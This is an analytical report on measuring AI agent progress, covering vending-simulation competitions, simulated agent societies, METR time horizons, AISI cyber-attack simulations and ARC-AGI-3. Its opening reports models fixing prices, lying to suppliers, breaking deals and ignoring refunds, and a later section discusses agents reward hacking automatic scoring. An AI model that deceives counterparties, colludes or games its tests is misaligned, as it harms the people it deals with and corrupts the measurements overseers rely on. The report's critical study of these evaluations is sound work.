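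In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 had more chances to propose a deal because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 set its $11,182 record in runs without competitors. In the Arena, a separate test where models compete, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. Two other reports appear to combine the tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes invented supplier bids, broken agreements with rivals and ignored refund complaints to the record run. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)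 gives the $11,182 as the result of a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 was not the only model to break agreements in the Arena, since GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

The prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance by the end of the year, so it is unclear whether the operators permitted lying to a supplier. The agents also often wrote that they were in a simulation, where nobody would be hurt. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to induce it to.

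The transcripts show that the models did these things, but the tester chose the quotations, so they don't show how often. The transcripts also give little reason to think that a model becomes deceptive once it is capable enough. Ignoring a refund request takes little skill. GPT-5.5 refused to collude although it beat Fable 5 in the Arena, and Fable 5 lied to suppliers but earned less than Opus 4.7. Differences in training seem a more likely cause than size, though a more capable agent may profit more from a lie or a price agreement.

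### Simulated societies

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents together in simulated worlds for up to 15 days, with access to more than 120 tools. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and a fifth mixed them. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a startup that develops agent systems. Verdict reports that the company used the results to argue for stronger guardrails based on formal verification.

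The worlds developed very differently, but the study compares models from four developers, so it can't separate the effects of size and training. It also ran only one world per model, so it can't show how much the outcome would vary if the same model ran again. In the vending business, runs of the same model often varied widely.

The crime totals are also misleading. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) reports 683 simulated crimes in the Gemini world over 15 days. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) reports about 180 in the Grok world, but its agents had all died within four days. Both worlds therefore had roughly 45 crimes a day. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none, but many died because they failed at tasks needed to survive. The Claude agents committed no crimes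 in their own world but used coercion in the mixed one.

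## The length of tasks agents complete and whether the trend has broken

Bank balances in the vending simulation and item counts in Minecraft have no common unit, so they can't show how quickly agents in general are improving. METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, which puts GPT-2 and the models of 2026 on one scale. The series is long enough to check for a break in the trend, but it can't isolate the effect of size because it tracks successive model releases, which differ in other ways too.

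### From human working time to a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and has them work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a task length of 60 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

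An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand, on a separate set of practice tasks. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on tasks that take people t minutes, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a given β, a more capable agent has a higher α. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

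Suppose an invented agent has α = 4.16 and β = 0.69. Each doubling of task length then halves its odds of success.

| Time people need | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 17 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Unlike the formula for horizon length in steps, the curve does not assume a fixed error rate per step.

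A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR includes.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also give different impressions of the same release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Part of this gap may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the curve proposed by a METR researcher, with one β for all models, predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures.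 With a shared β, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two always rise together.

### The series from 2025 to 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

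The table gives the January values for five models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
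| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made the January values for recent models up to 20% too high.

The new tasks made progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite, and 59 times as long on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

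The doubling time also depends on where the fit begins. Using models released since 2023, METR estimated 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. Using only models released since 2024, it estimated 109 and 89 days. A doubling time of 89 days means growth of about 17-fold a year, compared with less than fourfold at the seven-month rate. The trend appears to have steepened around 2024, but the new estimates are based on fewer than a dozen record-setting models. For the full period since 2019, using old estimates for the earliest models, METR still got a doubling time of 196 days, and a single exponential fitted slightly less well than before.

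METR also moved to new testing software in January, but this explains little of the change. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software. On the new tasks, METR ran three models in both, and each model's horizon was almost the same in the two. The two setups were fairly similar, so the comparison doesn't rule out larger gains from a better scaffold.

Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration with Claude Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artefact. The model's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but its confidence interval starts at five hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six. METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its ability, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated in February, and when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview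 in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update found that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

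That is about 110 days per doubling, longer than January's 89-day estimate for models since 2024 and almost the same as the old suite's 109 days. If a working week is 40 hours, the increase from Opus 4.6 in February to Astra in September is also 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months per doubling. This comparison is rough because it uses two task suites, but it gives no sign of a further acceleration in 2026. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, but the March 2025 estimate was seven. The four-month figure would make the whole series look steadier than it was.

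### Why equal steps on the plot can differ in size

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these two increases are equally hard for AI systems, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the logistic formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that converts human time to AI difficulty. The curve could take any shape as long as difficulty did not fall as tasks got longer.

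The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that took people 3 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that took people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks and by 2 units from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, while models gain one unit of ability a year. The horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes in about ten weeks, then takes two years to reach 5 hours. Someone who saw only the horizon would report a sudden jump followed by a slowdown, although ability rose at a constant rate.

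Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian also offer a reason why METR's own plot looks so smooth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability, α, and rescaled it, the points almost coincided with METR's time horizons. METR's straight-line method may therefore measure general ability on the task suite more accurately than it measures the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But they assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising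 in a straight line on tasks longer than those METR had. Difficulty could flatten again, or rise steeply, over the much longer tasks in the November update.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that calling one release a leap and another a small step requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree represents the same change in temperature. He says no measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, nobody can establish a jump in capability in general, but a narrower claim, such as a trend break on a stated measure, can still hold.

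### Runs in which the agent cheated

An agent can get credit from the automatic scoring program by finding a way around the task, which is a form of reward hacking. METR uses keyword searches, language models and manual reading to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores.

How evaluators treat runs in which the agent cheated can matter more than the difference between two generations of models. METR's *Featured Research* list includes a report of 26 June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those runs were treated.

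A hypothetical example shows how the same runs can produce such different values. An agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the runs with cheating are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. On a curve as steep as the one in the table above, these rates imply horizons of about 11, 32 and 64 hours. A flatter curve would spread the horizons further apart.

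None of the three rules is obviously correct. An agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the run out is misleading if agents cheat mainly on tasks they can't do. At seven months per doubling, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than two and a half years of progress. A chart that includes only one of these values can therefore show the trend continuing or breaking sharply, depending on which one it includes.

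### Research tasks without a clear answer

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are too contrived to show much about real work. They are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom require agents to conserve a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. He also considers the human sample small and biased. METR acknowledges these features of its tasks and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

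The November update included two tasks that depend on judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The models' poor performance on these tasks limits what can be concluded from the working-week figure, though it does not establish a second trend.

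In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares METR's plot with data that AI companies have published on their own research. He estimates that agents complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's series gives tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that some of this gap was predictable, since a specialist can do a job up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer METR would time. He argues that the gap is larger than this difference explains, and that it is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose only slowly from June to October.

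In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks agents can complete appears to have grown faster at a 50% success rate than at 80%. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents' success on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October.

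This calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% values come from extending the curves to lengths well below the shortest of those tasks. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work by October. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's objection is mainly about reliability. OpenAI's agents became able to complete much longer tasks some of the time, but the length of task they could complete reliably barely changed. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

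METR has tested agents on an open-ended research problem by comparing how much they and people have to spend for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. Each run could cost up to $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour, though it considers that number very uncertain. The ability could have improved gradually even though the results resemble a jump, because the test couldn't distinguish smaller gains from noise.

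### Faster growth on a broader index

METR's tasks cover only a few kinds of technical work. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks capability more broadly by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. One benchmark can't cover many years, because weak and extremely weak models both score zero, and later models all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

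Suppose models A and B score 40% and 90% on an easy test, while B and C score 20% and 60% on a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B took both, and its scores show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can go on the same scale. The statistical method estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. The scale's points have no everyday meaning, unlike METR's hours, but Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

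Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures, including this index. It estimates that the best score on the index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. By Naam's conversion, that rate means the time horizon doubles every four months, which agrees well with METR's recent estimates.

This is the best evidence in these series for a trend break, because the steeper growth continued for many releases. It is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Epoch AI associates the acceleration with the arrival of models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI did not preview o1, its first such model, until September 2024. Epoch AI also warns that its measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

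### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

METR has since looked for a more recent break at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its researchers examined the company's unpublished data on test scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

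Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

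The estimate depends on the choice of data even more than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That lower figure would fit Naam's view that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. It would also fit Epoch AI's index, on which the best score from any developer rose at a fairly steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

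METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If a company's training compute quadruples every year both before and after October 2025, that growth may produce the same improvement each year, but it can't explain why the models began to improve faster. METR therefore attributes the additional progress to something else, but its finding leaves open how much of Anthropic's overall progress comes from scale.

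METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI can help researchers find better algorithms, prepare better training data or fix mistakes sooner, all of which can produce a better model of the same size. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them with their work and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR on training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running its own agents.

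Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Some of the public evidence is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave such answers little weight, because people gave them casually in Slack polls and because more productive individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster.

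The estimate still has practical consequences. Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The index can't show whether they had, because a factor of two is well inside the confidence interval.

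### A step at Claude Mythos or a steeper line

Some observers saw a break in the trend earlier in the year, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its plot. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph because METR could no longer measure the limits of such models. Marcus replies that this is true only at 50% success, and that the same tasks can still measure these models at 80% or 95%. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. Marcus adds that Mythos was not far from the trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

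Marcus believes that much of the recent progress comes from tools and scaffolds, not from larger models. He may be right, because METR chooses a scaffold for each model and its results include the scaffold's effect. But he cites no experiment that holds the model fixed and changes the scaffold, so how much scaffolds contribute remains a guess.

METR's study of Anthropic revived the dispute over whether the trend has broken. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could also fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its document on its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 by including newer internal models. The three most recent of these finished training between July and October 2026.

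Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend requires later data. Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year, and a new model six months later scores 12 points higher instead of the expected 6. This could be a one-off jump of 6 points or a doubling of the rate. After another six months, the jump would give a total gain of 18 points and the doubled rate would give 24. Anthropic's internal models provide those later data points. They are better evidence against a single jump than the overall growth estimate is, because one jump in a short series also raises the average slope. But only people with access to Anthropic's data can check how those models performed, and three models trained within a few months are a small sample for establishing a lasting change.

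## Sudden score jumps on a simulated network attack and on interactive puzzles

Scores on one test can jump while a capability index rises steadily. In 2026, agents went from never finishing a 32-step simulated network attack to finishing it in six of ten attempts, and from under 1% to nearly 100% on a set of puzzle games. Both jumps came with new model releases, but they also depended on how testers scored the agents, how much computation they allowed and how much they let the agents remember.

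### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulation called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to a small company's network and tries to take full control of it. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished but averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

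Mythos Preview completed the task and Opus 4.6 did not, but Mythos Preview's average number of steps was only about a third higher. The formula for all-or-nothing scores explains much of the difference between these two results. The table assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that the first failure ends the attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
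|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23 |

On these assumptions, an average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3% success per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. The error rate per step would have halved, and the chance of finishing would have risen from 21% to 46%. Both models finished less often than that, but ten attempts are too few to contradict the prediction or to rank the models by completions alone. If both had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have made all three completions about one time in ten.

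Real steps don't behave this way, partly because an agent that fails at a step can try again. AISI's simulation makes retrying easy because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success at a step therefore depends partly on how many tokens the agent has left. Some steps are also much harder than others. In Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never completed the attack.

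Because some steps are harder than others, the average number of steps completed doesn't determine how often an agent finishes. An agent that always gets stuck after step 16 averages 16 steps and never finishes. Another that completes no steps in half its attempts and all 32 in the other half has the same average. A single hard step near the end could keep completions at zero through several generations of models, until one gets past it.

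### Token budgets and AISI's earlier trend

AISI gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the budget doesn't explain the gap between them. But it does affect whether a model finishes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget. Comparisons with much older models are less fair, because AISI ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens.

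On shorter tasks that test one skill at a time, the leading models' scores were closer together. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. This fits the idea that small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. But easy tasks can also hide real differences, because several models solve nearly all of them.

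AISI also uses its shorter tasks to estimate a time horizon for cyber work, at 80% success and with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it didn't depend on one unusual release.

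Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Its tasks also can't measure how far above the old trend the two models are, because only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The token limit probably makes the rise look smaller than it is, since recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens.

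The later version of Mythos Preview was a newer checkpoint, meaning a version of the same model saved later in its development. A new checkpoint normally has the same number of parameters, so its better results are more likely due to further training than to a larger size. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by that much by chance almost one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

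### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed a very different test, in which agents have to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each with several levels. On every turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation tries to avoid similarities with existing games.

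ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games. It had ten members of the public try each one and accepted only games that at least two completed. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. If a typical successful person finished a level in h actions and the agent finished it in a, the agent's score for that level is

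S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a human, mainly to save money.

| Agent's actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| Same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |
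| More than 5 times as many | 0% |

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. The agent has to finish the levels in order, so if it gets stuck on the second, it earns nothing for the last three. Its score for the game also can't exceed the combined weight of the levels it finished.

The scoring is therefore strongly non-linear, and very low scores are hard to interpret. An agent would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of every five-level game and took 3.7 times as many actions as a person.

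Scores also depend on the human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize first compared agents with the second-best of the ten players. Against that baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at the March 2026 release, 0.37%, while Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In April, ARC Prize published scores based on a more typical player, which put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

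### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely moved at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, but ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the prompt had changed and now invited models to carry notes from one turn to the next. The new prompt may have caused part of the rise.

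The larger jumps began in July. The scores below are for 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish. The last column estimates how likely each model was to solve the next level, assuming that every game has five equally hard levels and that the model plays as efficiently as the human baseline on each level it solves.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Implied chance of solving each level |
|---|---|---|---|
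| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 88% |

Between Opus 5 and Astra, the score doubled, but the implied chance of solving a level rose by only a quarter. The score exaggerates such differences because the levels come in a fixed order and later ones count for more. The earliest figure is probably too low, because a model that wastes actions gets less credit for the levels it solves. But using fewer actions on the same levels can raise a score at most 25-fold, from 4% of the available credit to all of it. Opus 5 scored 60 times as much as Opus 4.6, so it must have finished more levels.

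ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern within games. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected agents to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. For such a model, squaring the ratio makes little difference, so the score mainly reflects how many levels it worked out. But a sudden change within one game doesn't imply a sudden change between models. If each new model works out a few more games than the last, the average over 55 games will rise gradually.

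ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar but less precise notes. This suggests that Astra was better at an existing strategy, though ARC Prize did not count how often each model used it.

Some of Opus 5's improvement may be specific to this kind of game. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

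Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic used in training. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two puzzles are weak evidence, but if Ning is right, a developer could produce a jump like Opus 5's by adding relevant training, without making the model larger.

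### What the two harnesses change

ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so that differences in score come, as far as possible, from the models.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this harness prevented its model from learning. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and their accompanying short notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

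OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning between turns and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the experiment is still useful because the model did not change.

ARC Prize answered that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July came from the scaffold.

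In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness and a new one, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had done. It ran each harness at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
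|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, more effort usually helped, but Astra did better with no effort than with low effort. Scores in the Provider Adapter were too close to 100% for effort to matter much.

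Better memory also reduced token use and running time. On games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, so using more tokens or time can't explain the higher score.

TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a widespread comparison that it had made itself. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the gap and the change of harness for the other 37. This split is approximate because a better harness may help one model more than another.

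Scaffolds had produced extreme results even with the models that scored under 1%. A team at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search its history. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such scaffolds succeed on games their designers have seen but not on new ones. The example does not clearly support this, because the game with the high score is not among the three that the paper says the designers worked on. The scaffold may have worked on one new game and failed on another.

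In April, ARC Prize also entered a scaffold filled with as much human knowledge of the games as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. We can infer almost nothing about the model from that score. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages memory without supplying a strategy for the games, so Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the model can work out the rules when it can remember its earlier reasoning.

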